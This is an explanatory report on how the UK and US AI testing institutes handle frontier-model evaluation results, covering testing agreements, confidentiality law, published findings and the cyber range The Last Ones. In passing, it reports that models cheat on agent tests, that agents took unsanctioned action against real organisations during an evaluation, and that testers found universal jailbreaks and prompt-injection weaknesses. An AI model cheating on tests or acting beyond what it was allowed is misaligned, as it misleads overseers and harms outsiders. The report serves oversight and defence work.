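# How AI safety institutes' test results reach cyber, biosecurity and infrastructure defenders

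## The institutes, the defenders and what a test result contains

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They often test models before public release. The results matter a great deal to the cyber agencies, hospitals, utilities and public health bodies that took no part in the tests but would have to cope if someone used those abilities. Whether the results reach them depends partly on voluntary agreements with AI companies and partly on how each government shares information internally, and much of this happens out of public view.

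### Two institutes and their changing names

The British institute came slightly before the American one. The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. The United States announced its own institute the same month. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped these two with a Japanese counterpart and described all three as technical government institutions with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

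Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the UK's Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security". The institute had set out in 2023 to study every risk from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Under its new name it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", eWeek reported, although Kyle said its work would not change. A UK Parliament written statement announced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a commitment to test models from any country, open or closed. The narrower remit has an advantage for passing on warnings, because cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime all have people whose job is to defend against them, which is much less true of bias.

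The AI Security Institute (AISI) now has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up that department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet shows that AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, while cyber security policy went to a different department. In SC Magazine UK, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic asked whether the two fields could stay coordinated after the split, given how closely AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) need to work together.

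The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI on 3 June 2025. The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and became industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government had adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) describes that change in terminology. Most of the centre's published tests appeared under the name CAISI.

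CAISI is the smaller and less settled of the two. The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It has had no permanent director since Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST is filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

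Neither institute is a regulator, and AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access only after 17 days. CAISI's position is no firmer, since the law does not codify its functions, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. A worrying test result therefore triggers nothing automatically, and neither institute can order a developer to delay a release or a hospital to patch its systems. techUK (2024), the British technology trade body, described AISI's tests as early warning signs rather than stamps marking a system "safe" or "unsafe", and an early warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can respond.

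### How a test runs

An institute needs access to a model before it can test it. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI that it had since renegotiated. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements are voluntary, and their confidentiality terms affect what happens to the results.

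Released models have safeguards, meaning the refusal training and filters that stop them from helping with harmful requests. A tester who got only refusals would learn very little about what the model can do, so developers often supply a version with the safeguards switched off. HPCwire's *Commerce's CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Testing Pacts* (2026) describes the May agreements as covering models "with safeguards stripped". Testing this version measures what an attacker could do with the model if nothing blocked them. Testers can also leave the safeguards on and try to get past them, which measures how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

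The institute then gives the model tasks to complete. In cyber testing, these run from short puzzles, such as finding the flaw in a piece of code, to attacking a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, from start to finish. Biological and chemical tests rely more on specialist questions and on planning or troubleshooting laboratory work, and experts judge the answers. Evaluators repeat tasks, since a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. They also have to check that successes are real, because models sometimes cheat on agent tests, a problem CAISI has discussed on its research blog.

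In a post on its own cyber testing, the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine evaluation. When a test affects outsiders like this, the people and organisations targeted need a warning the same day.

Finally, the result goes back to the developer, who can retrain the model, add a filter, delay the release or go ahead regardless. The institutes describe this step more readily than any other. CAISI lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of its agreements, and AISI says it supports companies' safety-related decisions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests.

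### What exists at the end

A test result contains several kinds of material, some of which would help a defender much more than others. The headings below are based on how such tests work and are not the institutes' own.

| Material | What it contains | What a defender could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Success rates on each task, usually set against earlier models | See that a type of attack has become easier, and reorder priorities; nothing specific to fix |
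| Transcripts | The record of the model's commands, tool use and output | Learn the order and speed of an attack; write detection rules; build realistic exercises |
| Attack methods | The particular technique, tool or software flaw that worked | Patch or block it |
| Safeguard weaknesses | The prompts or tricks that got past refusals and filters | Judge how far to rely on the developer's protections; the repair itself is the developer's job |
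| Judgement of risk | The institute's view of what the other material means | Decide on money, staffing and deadlines |

The parts of a test result that are most useful to a defender are also the most useful to an attacker. A score can encourage an attacker but gives little practical help. A working method, or a transcript that shows one, is close to a set of instructions. This is worse in biology, because nobody can send out a patch afterwards.

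Cyber results can also seem more specific than they are. A cyber range is a made-up network, so a model that breaks into one has not found a hole in any particular hospital's defenses. The test shows that exploiting some familiar weakness (an old server, a reused password, a flat internal network) no longer takes a skilled human. Somebody has to turn that finding into advice before a hospital can use it. Tests that involve real software are the exception, because the model may find an actual flaw. The software has an identifiable maintainer, and security researchers have long-established ways of reporting flaws.

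An institute can pass on a judgement of risk without the evidence behind it. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, and his office published the four-page letter the next day. AISI said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A prime minister can act on that judgement, but a network engineer at a water company mostly can't.

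### Who could act on a warning

National cyber agencies are the obvious recipients for a cyber finding. The NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on cyber defence. Its nearest American equivalent, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), works with the operators of critical infrastructure. Either could take a transcript, work out what the attack would look like on a real network, and issue an alert explaining how to spot it. Both have technical staff who can handle raw material and experience of keeping it secret. But CISA may lack the capacity, because the US administration has cut its staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center.

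Government departments responsible for a sector, such as health, energy or finance, need less technical detail. They can press companies to move faster, pay to replace old equipment, or change the rules. The US Treasury also has a direct role in AI testing, because President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave it, CISA and the National Security Agency the job of setting up a classified testing process. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations.

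Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) are membership bodies through which organisations in one sector exchange security warnings. An ISAC for hospitals, for example, could work out which medical devices a general alert applies to, then tell its members without publishing the information.

Operators of essential services are the only people on this list who can change the systems under threat. They can install a patch, disconnect a machine that never needed to be online, or rehearse running a plant by hand. To do this, they need to know what to change and how soon, but hardly anything about the AI model. When the government announced new AI defences in October 2026, it named hospitals and utilities as the services it wanted to protect better (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

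Biosecurity and public health bodies would use a warning differently. If a test showed that a model could talk a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen, they might tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders, watch more closely for unusual outbreaks, or bring forward work on diagnostics and vaccines. Most of these measures take months or years. The institutes already have ties to some bodies with relevant expertise. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* lists the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory among AISI's partners, and the US institute has worked with the National Institutes of Health.

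All these defenders have limited time to prepare. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a few closed models, which run on their developers' own computers, so the developers can filter requests, watch for abuse and ban accounts. Later a similar ability appears in an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. The time between the two events is the open-weight lag, which AISI recently measured at four to seven months for cyber abilities. A pre-deployment test adds a little to that time, because the institute learns of the ability before the public does, but every week that a finding waits for clearance takes some away. If the lag is five months and a usable warning takes three to arrive, a hospital has two months to do work that it might normally spread over a year. Sometimes there is almost no time.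 When AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3, its developer had released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes found that it trailed the leading American models. Defenders may also face attacks during the lag, because attackers can misuse or steal a closed model.

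### Four places a result can go

The model's developer routinely receives the result. Onward transmission means passing the result to anyone other than the institute and the developer. It has three possible destinations, which are easy to confuse.

The institutes' channels to the rest of government are the best documented. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies as bodies with which the centre coordinates its evaluations. The centre also chairs a taskforce on AI and national security, whose founding members included CISA, the National Security Agency and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories; by May 2026 more than ten agencies took part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. AISI says it informs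 policymakers across the UK and allied governments. This evidence shows that channels exist, but not that any particular finding was sent through them, and an official who hears that a model is dangerous may never see the transcript.

An institute could share a result in confidence with selected outside defenders, such as a utility, a software maintainer or an ISAC. This route would give details to the people able to use them while keeping them from attackers, but the institutes' descriptions of themselves omit it. NIST's list of functions names federal agencies, AI developers and evaluators, but no infrastructure operators or ISACs, and AISI's account of its work is similarly about governments and AI companies. A cyber agency may well pass the warning on to defenders, but they would then depend on what that agency received and was allowed to share.

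The public is the last audience for test results, and the institutes now aim to share less with it than they once did. In 2023 the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would "make its work available to the world". By February 2024, techUK was reporting that AISI would publish only selected portions of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. AISI can still publish quickly. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it released findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026. In the US, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported in June 2026 that CAISI expected to keep evaluating models and working with other agencies, even as its freedom to tell the public came into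 doubt. If CAISI stopped publishing, other government agencies could still receive its findings, but a hospital that relies on its publications would not see them.

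## What the testing agreements say about access and confidentiality

Before AISI or CAISI can warn a hospital about a model, it has to consider what it promised the model's developer. The British government has published three memoranda with AI developers, all short and none legally binding. NIST does not appear to have published any of the American agreements, so outsiders have only its announcements. They can learn a fair amount from this material about how the institutes get access to models, but very little about who may hear the results. It includes no term on passing results to the people who run a hospital or a power grid.

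### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which records what two parties intend to do but often does not legally bind them. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. It planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the agreements went further than the voluntary safety commitments sixteen companies had already made to the Biden administration, because they let the government review models.

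CAISI later renegotiated these partnerships. The only public explanation is part of a sentence in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It says the new terms reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say which terms changed, so it is impossible to tell whether CAISI gained or lost freedom to share what it finds.

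NIST disclosed more about the May 2026 agreements themselves. They cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and other research. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests the practice is common but leaves unclear whether the agreements require it. A company could presumably supply a model with its usual safeguards and still comply with its agreement.

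Staff from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the national security taskforce that CAISI chairs. An analyst from another agency who helps run a test learns what happened firsthand, without anyone having to clear and send a report. This is the closest thing in the American announcements to a term on passing on results, and it applies only within the federal government.

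The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can draw on secret knowledge of, say, how a foreign intelligence service breaks into networks. But testing there could make the results harder to pass on, because officials may share classified information only with people who hold a security clearance and need it for their work. Most staff at a water company have no clearance. NIST has not explained whether the results of such tests are also classified, or whether CAISI prepares an unclassified version.

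The British institute was prominent in the 2024 announcement but is missing from the 2026 one. Its absence shouldn't be given much weight, since Microsoft announced agreements with both institutes together. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's American work as building shared datasets and testing methods, and compares the tests to checks on airbags and brakes. It gives no terms for handling the results.

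### The British memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed AISI until July 2026, signed memoranda with three developers in 2025. The memoranda, which are on the government's website, mostly cover topics such as public services, scientific research and economic growth. Each has only a short passage about AISI.

Anthropic's agreement came first, in February. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and AISI would continue their research into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and work together to reduce those risks. The memorandum does not commit Anthropic to providing a model before release, with or without safeguards.

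DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July with looser terms, listing what the partnership "may include". The list includes a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI and work to "deepen knowledge across government" about what models can do and the risks they bring. This is the only one of the three British texts that expressly provides for knowledge about model risks to spread across government, though only as something the parties may do.

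Google DeepMind made the firmest offer on access, in December. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) gives AISI "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models. The two sides also exchange technical information about emerging security risks and signs that AI progress is speeding up. The company has separately committed to exploring with the government how AI could strengthen national cyber resilience, including by finding and fixing threats at scale. That project could help defenders a good deal, but the memorandum does not connect it to AISI's test results. The only rules on handling information concern data privacy, chiefly personal data, and so do little to address sensitive test results such as a record of a model breaking into a network. The memorandum runs for 36 months, and AISI's move to the Cabinet Office need not affect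 it because DSIT signed on behalf of the Crown.

All three memoranda leave room for separate, binding agreements. Non-disclosure contracts probably exist, since a developer would normally want one when sending out an unreleased model with its safeguards off, but the memoranda do not confirm this.

On the day of the December memorandum, Google DeepMind announced another memorandum, directly with AISI, for research. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, explained that it covers access to the company's proprietary models, data and ideas, along with joint publications. The research topics are how to monitor a model's reasoning, how AI affects people's wellbeing, and what it could do to the economy. The promise of joint papers on these subjects is welcome, but it is not a promise to publish how well a model performed on a cyber range. Isaac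 and Larter also noted that Google DeepMind had worked with AISI on testing since November 2023, two years before either memorandum. The published memorandum does not include the terms on which that work began.

Even less is public about AISI's May 2026 agreement with Microsoft. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists the subjects as dangerous capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards, and how conversational AI behaves with users in sensitive situations. It describes the relationship as "two-way collaboration" and gives no further terms.

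| Agreement | Access to models | Feedback to the developer | Sharing within government | Publishing test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Before and after release | Suggested safety improvements | No stated term | No stated term |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Supports voluntary product improvements | Other agencies' staff may join tests | No stated term |
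| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | No specific term | Joint work to reduce risks | No stated term | No stated term |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | No specific term | Possible joint work on safeguards | Possible work to spread knowledge | No stated term |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Priority technical access | Exchange of technical information | No stated term | No stated term |
| AISI with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Proprietary models and data, for research | Joint research | No stated term | Joint research papers only |
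| AISI with Microsoft, May 2026 | No specific term | Joint research | No stated term | No stated term |

AISI and CAISI have both published test results, so they evidently can in some cases, and missing information about publication does not mean that it is forbidden. Outsiders cannot find out whether the developer has to agree first, how long it has to object, or whether the institute could publish anyway in an emergency.

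### Attempts to see more

No copy of a CAISI testing agreement seems to have been released through a freedom-of-information request. The nearest attempt was by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, which in August 2026 requested a different document, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. That framework followed from the executive order of June 2026. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the organisation's decision to sue for the framework.

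The government answered on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them in full. Protect Democracy had narrowed its request in September, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement reached that month. One record was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal material, but did not cite the exemption for companies' business secrets.

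So for that document, at least, the stated obstacle was the government's own secrecy, which a company's consent would not have removed. We can learn little about the testing agreements from this case. The reply covered four government bodies, but not NIST.

In Britain, even the list of models tested is confidential. Google DeepMind had disclosed that AISI tested its Gemini 3 model before release, and in January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same access to their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, and added that AISI aims to publish results where it can. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange. If AISI publishes nothing about a new model, defenders such as a hospital's security team can't tell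 whether AISI found nothing to worry about, found something it could not publish, or never had access to the model.

Some of the secrecy protects the tests. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, said it keeps the details of its methods confidential because a developer that knew them could manipulate the outcome. For example, a company that had seen the questions could train its model to do badly on them. This is a good reason to withhold the questions, but a rather weak one for withholding the finding.

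### What NIST's other contracts look like

The contract terms NIST has published for other AI work show how confidentiality clauses can operate, but CAISI's testing agreements may have quite different terms.

One agreement comes from Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme in which people try out companies' chatbots on harmless tasks such as planning meals. The contract, NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement for Proprietary Software, Proprietary Data, and Non-Proprietary Data*, treats the software and passwords that connect NIST to the chatbot as proprietary, but not the chatbot's replies.

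NIST may use the proprietary material only for the research project and may not redistribute it unless the contract expressly allows this. It must delete the material within 60 days of the project's end, but may keep one secure copy to show that it complied. Contractors collect the users' questions, the replies and the assessors' scores, and remove personal details before passing everything to NIST. NIST may, however, publish the anonymised replies, logs and scores, and its own analysis, at its discretion. The contract gives the company no right to review a draft.

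The company has less freedom than NIST. It may release its own chatbot's replies only after the project ends, and it may not release the rest of the logs. Either side can leave with 30 days' notice, but if the company leaves, NIST can keep using the replies it has already collected.

This arrangement would be hard to apply unchanged to a test for dangerous abilities. In ARIA the replies are about dinner, so NIST can publish them without objection. In a cyber test, the replies may contain a working attack. An agreement that copied ARIA's division would protect the login details and leave the most hazardous part of the result open to publication. The testing agreements probably divide the material differently, but the public can't see how.

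The ARIA contract also has no procedure for urgent warnings to third parties. It preserves federal employees' whistleblower rights, including the right to report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. These offices investigate wrongdoing, and an employee who reported a danger to them would still not have told hospitals what to patch.

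A second type of contract is the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, which federal laboratories use for joint research with outside partners. NIST requires organisations selected for its AI consortium, which contribute expertise, products, data or models, to sign a consortium version of this agreement. CAISI has also signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for computing on data its owners don't want to reveal. According to NIST's *Announcement*, the aim is to find ways to test AI rigorously while keeping the model, the data or the test questions confidential.

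Much of the confidentiality in CRADAs comes from the federal statute that authorizes them. An agency may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it receives from its partner company. It may also withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them. That is many times longer than open-weight models take to match the cyber abilities of leading closed models.

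Outsiders cannot tell whether this protection applies to CAISI's tests. NIST described the 2024 documents as memoranda of understanding and the 2026 ones simply as agreements. If these documents are CRADAs, the statute would allow, but not require, CAISI to withhold some of its own results for five years.

### The law around the contracts

Even without a contract, the US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information learned on the job, unless another law authorises the disclosure. The penalty is dismissal, plus a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Sharing with another agency for official work is much easier to justify than sharing with a private utility, so a cautious NIST lawyer would treat the two differently.

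The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 covers roughly the same information as the Trade Secrets Act. The exemption allows an agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a company. The Supreme Court made it easier to use in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A company no longer has to show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. The exemption applies if the company normally keeps the information private and gave it to the government on an assurance of privacy. A confidentiality clause in a testing agreement would help provide that assurance, making a later request for the material more likely to fail.

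Exemption 4 covers some parts of a test result more clearly than others. A description of a developer's filters came from the developer. A score on a cyber range came from CAISI, which designed and ran the test, and courts have generally been reluctant to treat information that an agency creates as "obtained from" a company. The government would therefore have a weaker case for withholding the score under Exemption 4, unless the score revealed something the company had supplied. The CRADA statute was written to address this sort of gap, so the legal form of the agreements matters. If CAISI ran the test in a classified setting, the government could use the separate exemption for classified records.

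Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has similar protections. Section 41 exempts information that a public body obtained from someone else, if the other party could sue for breach of confidence over its release. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm commercial interests, and section 24 covers national security. Under sections 43 and 24, officials must weigh the public interest in releasing the information against the public interest in withholding it. Section 41 has no such step, although a court would consider the public interest when deciding whether a breach of confidence occurred. Section 23 is an absolute exemption for information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies. It would cover much of what passes between AISI and the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ.

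English law allows people to break a confidence to prevent serious harm. In *W v Egdell* (1990), a psychiatrist examined a detained patient on the instructions of the patient's lawyers, concluded that the patient was still dangerous, and sent the report to the hospital without consent. The Court of Appeal held that the disclosure was justified, partly because the report went to the authorities responsible for the patient and not to a newspaper. AISI could make a comparable argument for confidentially warning the NCSC about a model that was about to be released. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that argument when the evidence of danger is a model's score on a simulated network. Even if it did, the developer might stop cooperating with the institute.

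Freedom-of-information law covers only what outsiders can demand, and doesn't require AISI or CAISI to seek out a utility and warn it. However, while the details of a company's safeguards are that company's secret, neither country's protection of business secrets obviously covers a general statement that advanced models can now carry out a certain type of attack. A careful official could probably say, without naming the model, that old, unpatched servers have become easier to break into.

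### How results pass between the two institutes

The British and American institutes made their own agreement in April 2024. According to the summary in the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, they would test models jointly, share research findings, exchange staff and share access to models. Sharing access goes further than sharing results because it suggests that one institute could examine a model given to the other. The summary does not specify whether the developer would have to agree.

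The best early example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. Anthropic gave the model to the British institute before release. The British institute tested it and shared the results with the US institute under the memorandum between them, according to an Anthropic blog post quoted by MeriTalk. The US institute did not announce its own agreement with Anthropic until the end of August.

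The example shows that a result can pass from the institute that produced it to another government. We know about the transfer because Anthropic chose to mention it, but the company did not specify whether the Americans received scores, transcripts or just a summary. There is no public sign of what they did next, such as telling CISA.

In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made specific security improvements after joint research by CAISI and the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI credited the companies with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The feedback worked as intended, but the flaws were in the companies' own systems, so the companies were the right people to tell. The case therefore offers little evidence about findings that only a hospital or a software maintainer could act on.

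A later technology agreement between the two governments, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain, also mentions the institutes. The clause on them covers better measurement and standards, a better understanding of the most advanced models, and staff exchanges. It contains no explicit commitment to share test results, though understanding each other's models would be difficult without sharing some. The institutes were still working together in July 2026, when they jointly assessed Kimi K3.

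### Does confidentiality buy access?

The first argument for confidentiality is that AISI relies on the developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it. Developers take a risk when they cooperate, because they may hand over an unreleased product, a version that will answer harmful requests, and a description of the defences that normally stop the model answering them. A leak would help competitors and criminals. A developer that stopped trusting AISI could refuse to share its next model, send it the day before launch, or leave the safeguards on. AISI would then have less to tell the NCSC or anyone else.

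Access is certainly fragile. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the White House changed its mind after its request had interrupted access. But that pressure came from a government and had nothing to do with a leak. There is no well-known case of a developer withdrawing because an institute shared a result too widely. The idea that one would is plausible but largely untested.

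The main objection to this arrangement is that it gives the tested company influence over who gets warned, even without a formal veto. An institute that wants access to the next model has a reason to keep the company happy about this one. The company's interests only partly match the public's. It wants to know about flaws it can fix, but it may be much less keen for thousands of utilities to hear, a week before launch, that its new product is unusually good at breaking into networks. No public evidence shows that a developer has blocked such a warning, but because the agreements' terms are hidden, it would be hard for outsiders to notice if one had.

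The companies also seem freer than the institutes to talk about the testing. Anthropic disclosed where the results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet went. Google DeepMind disclosed that AISI had tested Gemini 3, while the minister would not discuss access to the other companies' models. NIST referred readers to the companies' blogs for details of the 2025 security fixes. The ARIA contract does roughly the opposite, letting NIST decide what to publish and putting the tighter limits on the company. Companies had much less to lose by signing it, since ARIA deals with meal plans, but it shows that NIST can protect a company's software without giving up control of the findings.

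In its 2023 founding paper for the institute, the UK government noted that competition law and intellectual property concerns can stop AI companies from sharing information with one another. It suggested that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" and pass on what others, including regulators and private companies, needed to know. It also suggested a process for AI companies to disclose information about their systems to bodies responsible for public safety, and cited similar processes in cyber security, nuclear power and food safety. None of the three published memoranda sets up such a disclosure process.

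The AI Security Institute (AISI) now says it can't release all its results because they often contain sensitive material, and it is surely right. The rules for handling the results are much less sensitive. The government could publish a clause allowing AISI to tell the NCSC about a model's dangerous new ability without first asking the developer, and an attacker who read the clause would learn nothing about any model. If the agreements already contain such a clause, publishing it would answer much of the objection. If they don't, AISI may first have to get the developer's permission to warn the NCSC.

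## What the institutes publish and what a defender can learn from it

A hospital's security team can read the institutes' published results but not the testing agreements, and it may never learn what AISI told the NCSC. The published results range from a 21-page technical assessment to a few sentences in a company's own document, and the institute doesn't always choose the wording.

### Who writes what

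The most useful publications are reports on a named model. AISI writes these itself, and it has published findings that a developer would probably prefer to keep quiet. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI reported that a configuration problem had kept it from checking the final version.

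AISI was initially more guarded. Its first technical post, in May 2024, covered the cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities of five leading models and how well their safeguards worked. AISI identified the models by colour instead of name, so readers could learn roughly what the best models could do, but not which company had made them.

AISI now often names the models it tests, but its main overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), still pools their results. The report draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI meant it to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers", and withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the cyber tasks AISI rates as apprentice level. By autumn 2025, the best completed half.

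The anonymity matters more in the report's findings on safeguards. An expert needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for "Model A" and more than seven hours for "Model B", which came out six months later. A hospital choosing an AI supplier would want to know which company made Model B, but it can still use the general findings. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and safeguards were often much easier to beat outside biology. Security teams should therefore not count on an AI company's filters to keep attackers away.

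Developers also write about the institutes' tests in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The developer controls the wording. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that both institutes had tested the model for catastrophic risks, including cyber risks, but gave none of their results. Two months later, OpenAI gave more detail in its card for ChatGPT agent, reporting that AISI had found universal jailbreaks. These passages can at least confirm that a test took place, which the British minister would not do in January 2026. But a company has little reason to publish the findings that would most alarm a hospital, and outsiders can't compare its account with what the institute wrote.

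CAISI's recent reports are about Chinese models, and the developers have no obvious influence over how CAISI words them. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested the model, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, by downloading its weights from a public website and running them on its own cloud servers. It therefore needed no agreement with Z.ai and did not risk losing future access.

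Political pressure is a more likely influence on these reports. According to MeriTalk, the Trump administration ordered NIST to compare models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the result as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Still, the GLM-5.2 assessment doesn't read like propaganda. For example, CAISI recorded that none of the publicly available attacks it tried hijacked the model when the model was working as an agent.

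Some of what CAISI measures is more relevant to buyers than to people defending a network. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). That finding is a good reason for a hospital not to let a DeepSeek agent read its email, but it is little help in judging whether a criminal could use DeepSeek to break in.

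| Publication | Example | Who controls the wording | Main use to a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a named model | AISI on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The institute; any developer review is undisclosed | Judge what attackers could soon do |
| Anonymised or pooled report | *Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025 | AISI | Plan budgets around a trend |
| Passage in a system card | Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | The developer | Confirm that a test took place |
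| Report on a Chinese model | CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | CAISI, within the Commerce Department | Judge what attackers can download; decide whether to adopt the model |

### The Last Ones

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The network has about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

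The model starts with access to the network, as though somebody had already stolen an employee's login, and must copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the main stages: exploring the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing credentials such as passwords, using them to move between machines, and taking software apart to see how it works. The 32 steps form nine milestones, so testers can record how far a model got even if it never reached the database.

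The model works through an agent, a program that lets it run commands, read the output and decide what to do next. It has the tools in Kali Linux, a free operating system popular with security testers. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens (word fragments), or roughly 75 million English words. Models kept getting further as they used more tokens, so an attacker willing to pay for a longer run might do better than the published scores.

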